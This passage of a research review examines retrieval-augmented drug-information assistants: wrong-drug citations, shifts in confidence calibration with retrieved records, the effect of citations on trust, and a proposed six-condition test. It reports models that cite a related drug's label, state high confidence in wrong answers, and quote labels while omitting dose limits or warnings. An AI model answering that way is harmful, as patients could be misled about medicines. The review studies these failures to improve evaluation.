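The usual automatic checks miss deceptive grounding because they compare the answer only with the retrieved text, not with the drug named in the question. A faithfulness check on the Cipro answer would find each statement in the levofloxacin label. A citation check would confirm that the label exists and supports the sentence that cites it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) also call for testing whether the model relied on the document it cites. The Cipro answer would pass that test too, because the model did use the levofloxacin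 label.

Caruzzo and colleagues propose checking whether the cited evidence applies to the drug the user asked about. In the example, the question is about ciprofloxacin and the cited label is about levofloxacin, so the check would flag the answer. When the check was compared with human judgements, 97.0% of its flags were correct, and it caught 98.7% of deceptive grounding cases. At the deployed system's rate of 7.8%, 1,000 answers would contain 78 such errors. If the check were equally accurate there, it would catch 77 of them and wrongly flag about two other answers.

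Simply comparing drug names, even standardised ones, would be a poor way to do this check because it would reject some evidence that applies. The boxed warning about myasthenia gravis covers all fluoroquinolones, so a passage from levofloxacin's label can correctly support a warning about ciprofloxacin.

The opposite mistake, accepting a source that doesn't support the claim, is more dangerous. A trial report that compares two drugs contains both names, so it would pass a name comparison even if the model attributed one drug's results to the other. The check has to match each claim to the right drug.

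When Caruzzo and colleagues removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, the models stopped attributing it to the wrong drug, but all their remaining failures were invented claims. If a system answering a question about ciprofloxacin discards a levofloxacin label, it therefore needs to search again for the ciprofloxacin label and abstain if it can't find it.

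## Does retrieval raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy?

No published study seems to have measured calibration with and without records from DrugBank, DrugCentral or openFDA, so Δ, the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy, is unknown for drug assistants. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the wider field, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

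The available evidence comes from medical exams and general-knowledge questions, and it suggests that whether retrieval raises confidence more than accuracy depends on what the search returns. Accuracy usually rises more than confidence when the retrieved text contains the answer. When it doesn't, accuracy stays flat or falls, but confidence often doesn't fall, and in one model it rose sharply.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) comes closest to testing this on drug records. In the study, GPT-4.1 extracted facts from 1,000 FDA labels. The researchers estimated the model's confidence in each fact from its token probabilities and checked 110,664 facts. In most sections of the labels, GPT-4.1 was underconfident, meaning that more of its extractions were right than its confidence implied. The researchers suggest that the formulaic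 wording of labels makes extraction easier than the model's probabilities indicate.

That is mildly reassuring about copying from a label. But extraction tasks always include a label, so they can't be used to measure how having one changes a model's confidence. Answering a patient's question also takes more than copying, because the model has to work out whether the passage answers it.

### Supporting and irrelevant documents

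Ozaki and colleagues made the most direct medical comparison. They tested nine open models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,206 Indian entrance exam questions from MedMCQA and 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, a set of yes-no-maybe questions about research papers. Each model answered first without documents, then with a document explaining the right answer, then with that document and two irrelevant ones, and finally with three irrelevant ones. The irrelevant documents came from unrelated questions. They measured confidence as the rescaled token probability of the chosen option.

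Ozaki and colleagues conclude that supporting documents raised many models' confidence and that irrelevant documents rarely did. They take this as a sign that some models can distinguish relevant documents from irrelevant ones.

Their tables allow a stricter test, because they give confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If *a* is the accuracy, then

mean confidence = *a* · (mean confidence when right) + (1 − *a*) · (mean confidence when wrong)

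The next table applies this to the MedMCQA results for the five models that used the documents, with the documents placed before the question. Each cell gives accuracy, then mean confidence. Δ is in percentage points.

| Model | Closed book | Supporting document | Δ | Three irrelevant documents | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 52%, 57% | 86%, 96% | +5 | 52%, 85% | +28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 49%, 61% | 89%, 81% | −20 | 47%, 59% | 0 |
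| Qwen2.5 72B | 60%, 63% | 90%, 81% | −11 | 46%, 66% | +18 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38%, 40% | 73%, 50% | −23 | 32%, 39% | +6 |
| Meditron 70B | 36%, 41% | 68%, 50% | −22 | 36%, 44% | +3 |

With the supporting document, four of the five models gained far more accuracy than confidence. Llama 2 answered correctly 73% of the time at a mean confidence of 50%. Its calibration error rose from 2 to 22 points because it had become underconfident, which would lead a pharmacist using it to check answers that didn't need checking.

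Phi-3.5 is the clear exception to the conclusion about irrelevant documents. These documents left its accuracy at 52% but raised its mean confidence in wrong answers from 0.51 to 0.80. That confidence was 0.84 when the documents came after the answer options instead. Its calibration error rose from 6 points to 34, or to 43 when the documents came between the question and the options.

Irrelevant documents lowered Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy by 15 points but raised its confidence by 3. The rise is small enough to fit the conclusion, but the model's confidence should have fallen. Looking only at whether confidence rises misses the overconfidence that results when accuracy falls and confidence doesn't, which is probably the more common kind. Qwen2.5 14B's confidence did fall with its accuracy, both by about two points.

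The other four models (both sizes of Llama 3.1, PMC-Llama and Gemma 2) scored between 21% and 33% even when given the explanation, while guessing would score 25%. Llama 3.1 70B had scored 59% without it. Several of these models barely changed their confidence, but they are poor evidence about how documents affect confidence because they couldn't use the document at all.

The PubMedQA results are harder to use because the published confidence figures with documents are identical to those for MedMCQA, presumably through a copying error. The accuracy figures and calibration errors do differ, and they show the same contrast. Without documents, Phi-3.5 was right 33% of the time, with a calibration error of 48 points. With the supporting document, its accuracy rose to 82% and its calibration error fell to 15 points. With three irrelevant documents, accuracy was 22% and calibration error was 58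 points.

A drug search would probably be a harder test than this one. A failed search for ciprofloxacin is likely to return the label of levofloxacin, a closely related antibiotic, and that label is harder to dismiss than a document about an unrelated disease.

### The closed-book baseline in *NOVA*

In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues measured the confidence percentages that models state, which users can see, unlike token probabilities. Four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 2,550 general-knowledge questions, with three Wikipedia passages supplied for each question. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was above 0.4 for every model and reached 0.58 for one. They describe this as severely degraded calibration and attribute it to noisy passages.

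A high error with retrieval doesn't show that retrieval caused it, and the paper's closed-book baseline, reported in an appendix, suggests that it didn't. The averages below all use the same plain prompt.

| Model | Closed book | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
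| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All four models were therefore better calibrated with retrieval than without it, though they were still poorly calibrated. The gain came from three of the four question sets. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called StrategyQA, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.20 to 0.24 with one search method and to 0.30 with the other.

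If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so the change in ECE equals Δ. On that assumption, Δ averaged about −0.13 with keyword search and −0.10 with embedding search, which means accuracy rose more than confidence did.

Liu and colleagues suggest that passages help a model recall related facts and thereby detect gaps in its knowledge. The lower ECE could also come from higher accuracy alone, because an overconfident model's ECE falls when it gets more answers right. Confidence also became modestly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (average AUROC rose from 0.60 to about 0.64), which suggests that both explanations may apply.

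A second experiment shows that noisy passages still harm calibration. Two of the models received one passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The table gives average ECE, with a range where the order of the passages noticeably affected it.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The right one alone | 0.09 | 0.11 |
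| With two on the topic that don't answer the question | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| With two on unrelated subjects | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| With two that support a wrong answer | 0.45–0.53 | 0.46–0.51 |

The models stated higher confidence when the right passage came with others that added no evidence for the answer. When passages contradicted each other, accuracy fell but confidence stayed about the same. The models picked one of the competing answers and stated it as firmly as if the passages had agreed.

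Llama did worse still when it received only passages supporting a wrong answer. Its ECE reached 0.78 and its AUROC fell to 0.42, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. With only irrelevant passages, its ECE was 0.27, about half the closed-book figure. The irrelevant passages seem to have made Llama more cautious, although useless passages alongside a useful one made it more confident.

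The contradictory passages matter most for medicines because interaction databases disagree so often that a system pooling several of them will regularly give its model conflicting text. On this evidence, a small model's stated confidence gives the user little warning of the conflict.

### Five conditions for a measure of uncertainty

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, set out five conditions for how a good measure of uncertainty should respond to retrieved text. They assume that the text is correct and doesn't contradict itself. If a label gives 3,000 mg as a product's daily maximum, for example, the conditions are as follows.

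| Answer without the text | Answer with the text | Text supplied | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg | The label | fall |
| 4,000 mg | 4,000 mg | The label | rise |
| 4,000 mg | 3,000 mg | The label | fall |
| 3,000 mg | 4,000 mg | The label | rise |
| 3,000 mg | 3,000 mg | Something unrelated | stay about the same |

In the second row, the model keeps its answer although the label contradicts it. In the fourth, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, even though the text it was given contains the right one.

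They tested seven measures on two older 7B models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with 3,000 questions from each of three sets of trivia. All the measures rest on asking the model the same question ten times. Semantic entropy, for example, sorts the answers into groups *C* with the same meaning, finds the probability P(*c*ᵢ | *x*) of each group given the input *x*, and computes

SE = −(1/|*C*|) Σᵢ log P(*c*ᵢ | *x*)

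A low value means that the model keeps giving the same answer and finds it probable.

Measured uncertainty fell in the two cases where it should fall, but it mostly also fell in the two where it should rise. On one question set, retrieval lowered Llama 2's semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from 5.09 to 3.01 when the answer changed from wrong to right, from 4.19 to 3.41 when it changed from right to wrong, and from 4.10 to 3.38 when it stayed wrong.

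Even irrelevant text lowered average uncertainty, without improving accuracy. Mistral's semantic entropy on the same questions was 5.66 with no document, 3.73 with a deliberately irrelevant one and 3.26 with the right one. The irrelevant document therefore lowered entropy four-fifths as much as the right one did. For Llama 2, it lowered entropy less than a third as much.

The results for the fifth condition were mixed. When Llama 2 kept its answer after reading irrelevant text, it became somewhat less certain, with semantic entropy rising from 3.90 to 4.32. Its average uncertainty still fell, so the fall must have come from questions on which it changed its answer.

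Retrieval weakens a common way of checking a model, which is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. If the input contains the same record each time, agreement mainly shows that the record leads the model to a consistent answer, which the wrong drug's label could do just as well as the right one's.

### Models that search for themselves

In the studies so far, the researchers or their software chose the text. A model that runs its own searches might rely more on the results. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a search tool, and one trained by trial and error to search well. It measured their stated confidence on the questions all three got wrong, so the comparison isn't affected by which questions each version answered correctly.

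| | No tools | Prompted to search | Trained to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| Natural Questions: confidence when wrong | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA: confidence when wrong | 86% | 91% | 97% |

Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its remaining mistakes. Which effect was larger depended on the questions. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points, while confidence started near 88% and could rise by at most about 12, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy almost certainly narrowed. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, accuracy rose by 9 points, and confidence in answers that were wrong both with and without search rose by 11.

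By contrast, training the model to run Python code on mathematics problems lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to between 87% and 89%. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools, because search returns noisy text while code returns a definite result. They may be right, but the questions also differed, and errors may be easier for a model to detect in a calculation than in a trivia answer.

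A drug database could fall into either category, depending on how it is queried. Xuan and colleagues group API queries with web search, which would include a request to openFDA. They group SQL, a language for querying databases, with code, and a developer could use SQL to query a downloaded copy of DrugCentral. An exact lookup returns a definite result, but that result can still be a record for the wrong product.

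### Stronger models

All these experiments used small or old models, which tend to be badly calibrated even without retrieval. In Bentegeac and colleagues' closed-book tests on US licensing questions, calibration error exceeded 40 points for Phi-3-Mini and stayed under 10 for GPT-4o. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports similar figures for newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error of 0.07 at 76% accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.09 at 83%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, had 0.34 at 55%.

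The questions differ between these tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those in *NOVA*. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a leading model with retrieval will have an ECE above 0.4, or that retrieval will improve its calibration as it did for the small models. Much of their improvement may have come from correcting errors that they had already stated with great confidence, and a well-calibrated model makes fewer of those errors.

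There is little evidence on leading models with tools. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six of them 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, which the models searched with their own tools. Each model answered every question three times, first with only the relevant documents and then with the full folder. Accuracy was 83% to 89% with the relevant documents and 68% to 81% with the full folder.

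The clutter led four of the six models to volunteer more wrong answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 15% to 33%. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5 volunteered fewer, but they often used up their allowed searches and then had to answer anyway. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, which would make their confidence percentages useless for deciding which answers to check.

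Stated confidence depends on the model. In an easier test in the same paper, which involved reading values from charts, GPT-5.6-sol and Fable 5 were both right 97% of the time, but their mean confidences were 98% and 89% respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 98% confidence but was right only 84% of the time.

Sánchez, who works alone at a company called Toryx, found that several of the paper's conclusions changed depending on how answers were scored. Sánchez did not test the models without the documents, and could hardly have done so, because the documents were invented and no model could know their contents. The study therefore shows that leading models can be overconfident about text they have retrieved, but not that retrieval caused the overconfidence.

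Search also has mixed effects on forecasting. In *TimeSeek* (2026), it helped models predict economic and sporting events, but in politics and science it often made no difference or made predictions worse. The paper warns that search can worsen calibration, but also cites 2025 work by Lacombe and colleagues, who found that it improved calibration on general questions. Forecasting results are a poor guide to how search affects answers about drug facts, because no page contains the answer to a question about the future. Forecasting resembles the harder case, in which a search returns plenty of related text but no answer.

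None of these studies tests a leading model of late 2026 on the same questions with and without retrieval and records its confidence both times. Such a test would take few resources to run, and drug labels would be good material for it.

### Correcting the confidence

If confidence after retrieval is unreliable, a developer can train the model to state better percentages or adjust its confidence afterwards.

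Liu and colleagues trained models using three rules: ignore irrelevant passages, rely on the model's own knowledge when the passages contradict one another, and do the same when no passage helps. Each model first answered thousands of questions sixteen times. Software kept only the responses that judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, then chose the one for each question whose confidence best matched whether the answer was correct. This left about 2,000 examples, and each model trained on its own examples.

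The training lowered average ECE from 0.41 to 0.30 on the constructed passages and from 0.49 to 0.30 with real embedding search. Three of the models became slightly more accurate, but Llama's accuracy fell by about five points. Putting the rules in the prompt instead achieved about half of the gain on the constructed passages, and developers can do this with commercial models they can't retrain.

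One of their examples, a question about which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from, shows the limits of the remedy. One passage gave the right answer, Rigel VII, and two gave different wrong ones. Before training, Llama chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict, relied on its own knowledge instead and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The lower confidence is far more appropriate, but the answer is still wrong and matches none of the passages.

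The rule about conflicts needs to change for medicines. If two labels give different maximum doses, the assistant should report both figures and their sources rather than give the patient a dose from the model's memory, even with a stated confidence of 10%.

Xuan and colleagues instead built confidence into the reward that a model receives during training. An obvious reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Its flaw is that a right answer given with no confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, exactly as much as a wrong answer given with no confidence. Their version keeps the two apart. For a stated confidence *q*,

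reward if right = 1 + β₁ · (1 − (1 − *q*)²)
reward if wrong = −β₂ · *q*²

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. If both are 1, a right answer earns 1.99 at 90% confidence and 1.19 at 10%. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% and only 0.01 at 10%. The model gains by being right, and then by being honest about how sure it is. Training of this kind cut ECE by up to 68% compared with other methods while keeping accuracy competitive, and the benefit carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

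Soudani and colleagues left the model alone and adjusted the measured uncertainty *U* after the answer. Let *E* be how closely the answers with and without the text agree, and let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be how well the text supports the answer without it and the answer with it. All three run from 0 to 1. In the best version,

corrected *U* = (1.20 − 0.05·*E* − 0.05·*R*₁ − 0.90·*R*₂) · *U*

Uncertainty is multiplied by 0.20 when an answer is unchanged and fully supported, and by 1.15 when the model abandons a supported answer for an unsupported one. For Llama 2, these adjustments raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 on one question set and from 0.67 to 0.76 on another.

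Nearly all the weight falls on *R*₂, so the correction is in effect a test of faithfulness. It would catch a model that invents a dose the label doesn't contain. But a wrong dose copied faithfully from the database also has full support, and the correction cuts its uncertainty by 70% or more. The correction therefore depends heavily on the text being correct, a condition Soudani and colleagues state.

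Some developers would look something up only when the model is unsure of the answer it gives without retrieval. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested this idea on three sets of exam questions.

| Question set | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | AUROC of closed-book confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
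| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

The model's confidence predicted its errors well on question sets where retrieval made little difference. On MedXpertQA, however, where retrieval corrected 66 answers and made 13 correct ones wrong, confidence predicted errors no better than chance. Three question sets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a model with little information about a subject also has little basis for judging its own answers. A drug assistant that skipped retrieval whenever its model's confidence was high could therefore skip it for the rare drugs where the model most needs the label.

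## Do citations to official sources make readers trust an answer more than they should?

Patients often see links under a model's answer. A link to an FDA label is a good reason to trust an answer that the label supports, but it can also make a wrong or incomplete answer look sound. In experiments with the general public, citations raised trust slightly or had no measurable effect, and nobody has yet shown that they raise trust in answers to medical questions. There is better evidence that few readers open the links, and that those who do may not discover what the answer left out.

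### Answers with and without citations

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether references change trust in real answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. Of the 4,927 US adults they recruited in spring 2024, 785 saw nine answers with clickable references and 814 saw the same text without them. References raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). The rise was statistically significant for three topics, including inflation, but not for the two closest to medicine, universal healthcare and how often adults need vaccines.

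Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, and trust barely changed. They conclude that a "veneer of rigor" creates trust even when the references are invalid. The test gives this conclusion limited support, because the wording of the answers stayed the same and anyone who didn't click would probably have missed the bad link.

Google's answer about vaccines was wrong even without any tampering. It said that a booster given every ten years was recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range.

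In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues report an experiment from March 2024 in which 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had no citations, one or five, each shown as a number that revealed a web address when the mouse passed over it. For some participants, all the citations were random, with addresses taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

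Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and the gain was 0.27 points smaller for random ones. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations, and they don't test whether it differs from zero.

The 0.27 gap is puzzling because participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 10% of the answers that had any, so valid and random citations usually looked identical to them. Much of the gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The regression also treats one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every effect, including the 0.39, look more certain than it is.

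Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, came closest to studying a patient asking about a medicine. In June 2025, they showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The right labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the wrong one gave 500 mg. The screenshots had source icons under the answer, a confidence signal, both or neither.

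Adding source icons to the plain answer made no measurable difference to trust. But readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the three topics, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Showing a "high" rather than a "low" confidence signal raised the rating by 0.15, about as much as the answer being right did. Participants were slightly more sceptical of the medical answers than of the others. They saw only screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether working links would have helped them reject the answer with the fivefold overdose.

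### Clinicians' trust

Studies with clinicians find stronger effects, but they don't isolate the effect of citations as cleanly. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that adds references and previews of the source text. (UroBot runs on GPT-4o with retrieval, according to the review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*.) The urologists trusted UroBot more, but its recommendations were also right more often (73% versus 50%), so their extra trust may have been entirely justified.

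Adams, Marx and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 356 clinicians. They split AI treatment recommendations into single claims, linked each claim to a guideline, and reported a large increase in the clinicians' trust ratings. Greater trust is an improvement only if clinicians place it in the right recommendations, and an average trust rating can't show whether they did.

Doctors can also find evidence of quality reassuring without remembering it. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, tested a tool (not a language model) that predicts outcomes in myeloma, a blood cancer. Physicians rated it more reliable after reading how its makers had validated it, but most couldn't describe the validation afterwards. The pharmacists in the Chinese prescription study accepted a third of the alerts that a panel had judged false. Those alerts were based on official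 package inserts, which may have reassured the pharmacists in a similar way, though nobody tested that.

### How often readers open the links

People report more checking than researchers observe. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, only 39 said they never verified answers, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common ways to check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded what users of several chatbots did. ChatGPT users checked references most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even for chatbots with less accurate references.

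Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot. Checking the same source can reveal a misquotation or a label for the wrong drug, but not an error in the source itself.

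None of these studies measured how often patients who are about to take a medicine check the cited sources. These patients might well check more often than someone asking out of curiosity.

### Accurate sentences that mislead

A reader who checks every sentence of an answer against its source could still be misled. In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that accurate statements can mislead patients when an answer takes the statements out of context, omits relevant sources or goes along with a mistaken assumption in the question.

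Researchers submitted 178 queries to Google AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine: 39 about 13 disputed diagnoses and 139 about 28 medical procedures. They used GPT-4o to identify what each answer mentioned and spot-checked the results.

| Query | Fact that a patient would need | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a disputed diagnosis | Experts dispute the diagnosis | 100% | 100% |
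| Symptoms of a disputed diagnosis | Experts dispute the diagnosis | 56% | 69% |
| Complications of a procedure | How often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| Complications of a procedure | The procedure's benefits | 6% | 10% |

Both systems mentioned that a diagnosis was disputed every time someone searched for its name alone, so the information was available to them. They often left it out when the query assumed the diagnosis was valid, although a patient asking that way probably needed it more.

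The wording also changed the sources. Wong and colleagues asked why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the two sets of cited pages, *A* and *B*, by their Jaccard similarity:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, the two would share about three on Google and five on Perplexity. A worried patient and an optimistic one could therefore each find reputable links for what they already believed.

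One query was whether to have a double mastectomy, the removal of both breasts, for cancer. The answer correctly stated, with a citation, that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer returning. But it left out the source's caveat that the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular genetic mutations. Without that caveat, a patient could easily mistake other people's hopes for evidence of a benefit.

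Another of their examples, about medicines, fits the argument less well. Asked whether antibiotics cause colon cancer, Google answered that yes, taking them can slightly increase the risk. Wong and colleagues call this truthful on its own, but the studies behind it had found only an association. Since the answer is a causal claim, "unsupported" describes it better than "accurate but misleading".

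The study measured what answers contained but didn't test what patients concluded from them, so how many readers would be misled is unknown. It also didn't test the same models without retrieval. They might list complications and omit their frequency just as often, but those lists wouldn't link to respected medical sites.

### Can a reader check the claim from a quote?

Wong and colleagues argue that people searching for health information tend to favour what confirms their beliefs, in reply to the objection that readers can click on the sources and decide for themselves. The low click rates also cast doubt on that objection, though more readers might click if checking took less effort.

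There is some evidence that making citations easier to check helps readers judge claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and appeared to make incorrect ones seem less accurate.

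The medical equivalent would be an exact quote beside each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested whether 14 models could provide one. They used GPT-4o-mini to help write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They gave each model relevant sections and told it to attach a verbatim quote to every clinical claim. Software checked that the quotes were genuine. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether each quote supported the whole claim, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 70 cases.

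When a claim went beyond its quote, the same judge searched the rest of the text the model had read. The table combines the counts for three of the models.

| Share of clinical claims | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quote supports the whole claim | 37% | 76% | 74% |
| A detail is missing from the quote but present elsewhere in the text | 48% | 17% | 19% |
| A detail is missing from the quote and the judge did not find it elsewhere | 5% | 1% | 1% |
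| The claim is stronger or broader than the quote | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| No genuine quote accompanies the claim | 2% | 2% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotes for 98% of its claims, but a reader could fully confirm only 37% of the claims from those quotes. In one answer, it advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. The quote supported the dose and the purpose but didn't mention 12 weeks. A reader who saw the quote might assume it covered the timing too.

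The detail missing from the quotes was usually in the guideline text, so most of these claims were not invented. But a reader would have to search the guideline to check nearly half of Claude's claims, much as with an ordinary link. Most of the models improved when asked to quote support for every point, but the gap remained. The test was also favourable, because every question came from a guideline that contained the answer.

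Exaggerated claims are rarer but more worrying. Across the 14 models, about 6% of the claims with a genuine quote stated a recommendation more strongly than the quote did or applied it to more people. Changing "avoid" to "contraindicated" for ciprofloxacin would be an example. A careful reader can catch this because the quote and the claim are side by side.

### Two caplets every six hours

A quote doesn't help readers notice a missing condition if the quote omits it too. Suppose someone asks about Extra Strength Tylenol and an assistant answers, "You can take two caplets every six hours", quoting that part of the label's directions but leaving out the limit of six caplets in 24 hours. The quote is genuine and supports the whole claim, so the answer would pass every stage of the test by Zhang and colleagues. But someone who followed it for a full day would take eight caplets, two more than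 the label allows.

A patient who opened this label would probably notice the daily limit, because it is in the same directions. The relevant warning on the ciprofloxacin label is easier to miss. If an assistant tells a patient with myasthenia gravis that the 2022 label doesn't list the disease as a contraindication, and links to the Contraindications section, a patient who follows the link will find a short official list that agrees with the answer. The warning to avoid the drug is in a different section, so checking the citation could leave the patient more confident in a dangerous answer.

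## How can a test tell an accuracy gain from added confidence?

A test can separate a gain in accuracy from added confidence by asking a model the same questions with and without a drug database record and measuring both accuracy and confidence in each condition. Published evaluations of medical retrieval systems are rarely this thorough. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 of them, dated January 2024 to May 2026, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*). People rated the answers in 60% of the studies. Only 30% of the studies checked the retrieved text separately from the final answer, 26% checked whether that text supported the answer, and 6% tested what happened when sources conflicted.

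The review gives no figure for calibration because Zhao and colleagues did not record it. Their closest advice is to assess "user trust and calibration" when a system reaches a pilot with users. They also warn that researchers can credit retrieval with a gain that came from a new prompt, a different answer format or how the answers were marked. A good test therefore changes only the record.

### Six versions of each question

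Suppose the question is how much Extra Strength Tylenol an adult may take in 24 hours. The label's limit is six caplets, or 3,000 mg. The model answers six times, each time in a fresh session with web search turned off.

| Condition | What comes with the question | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Nothing | What the model can answer from training, and how sure it is |
| Answering record | The label's directions, including the six-caplet limit | Whether the model uses a fact that it has been given |
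| Silent record | The label's list of inactive ingredients | Whether the model recognises that the right label lacks the answer |
| Other drug's record | Directions from the label of an unrelated medicine | Whether the model notices that the record doesn't apply |
| Altered record | The same directions, with the limit changed to eight caplets | How often the model repeats an error, and how confidently |
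| Bare heading | "FDA drug label: Extra Strength Tylenol, Directions", with no text below it | Whether the name of an official source raises confidence |

The other drug's record, the altered record and the bare heading all look official but don't support the right answer. If they raise the model's confidence but not its accuracy, the model has become surer without good reason. The bare heading gives the clearest evidence of this because it has no medical content. Added confidence is easier to excuse with the altered record, because a careful pharmacist might also trust a label that gave a plausible wrong limit. The altered record mainly measures the harm a database error would do.

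Earlier studies used most of these conditions separately. Rayeed and colleagues used silent passages, Ozaki and colleagues used irrelevant documents, and Wu and colleagues altered doses. The nearest precedent for the bare heading is from Rao and colleagues, who gave an instruction to rely on LiverTox without providing its text. In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues combined several kinds of passage, but with small models and general-knowledge questions.

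The full records should have similar lengths and the same style of heading. People also need to check that each record meant to omit the answer does omit it. A passage that said only "two caplets every six hours" would fail, because a reader could use it to work out a daily total of eight caplets. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context is a suitable standard because it also excludes texts that support a wrong answer.

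The instructions must be identical in all six conditions, because small changes in wording can affect answers far more than a record does. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Adding one line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

This design measures how a model uses a record, not how well a search finds one. To predict the effect of a whole product, a developer can log how often its search returns each kind of record and weight the results accordingly. If *w*ₖ is the share of searches that return kind *k*, and Δₖ is the rise in confidence minus the rise in accuracy for that kind, then

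Δ for the product = Σₖ *w*ₖ · Δₖ

Suppose Δ, the gain in confidence minus the gain in accuracy, is −10 points when the search returns a record that answers the question, +15 when the record is for the right drug but doesn't answer it, and +20 when the record is for another drug. If a search returns these records 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the overall Δ is about −5. If a worse search returns them 50%, 35% and 15% of the time, it is about +3. The same model's accuracy would therefore rise more than its confidence with the first search, but less with the second.

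### Four groups of questions

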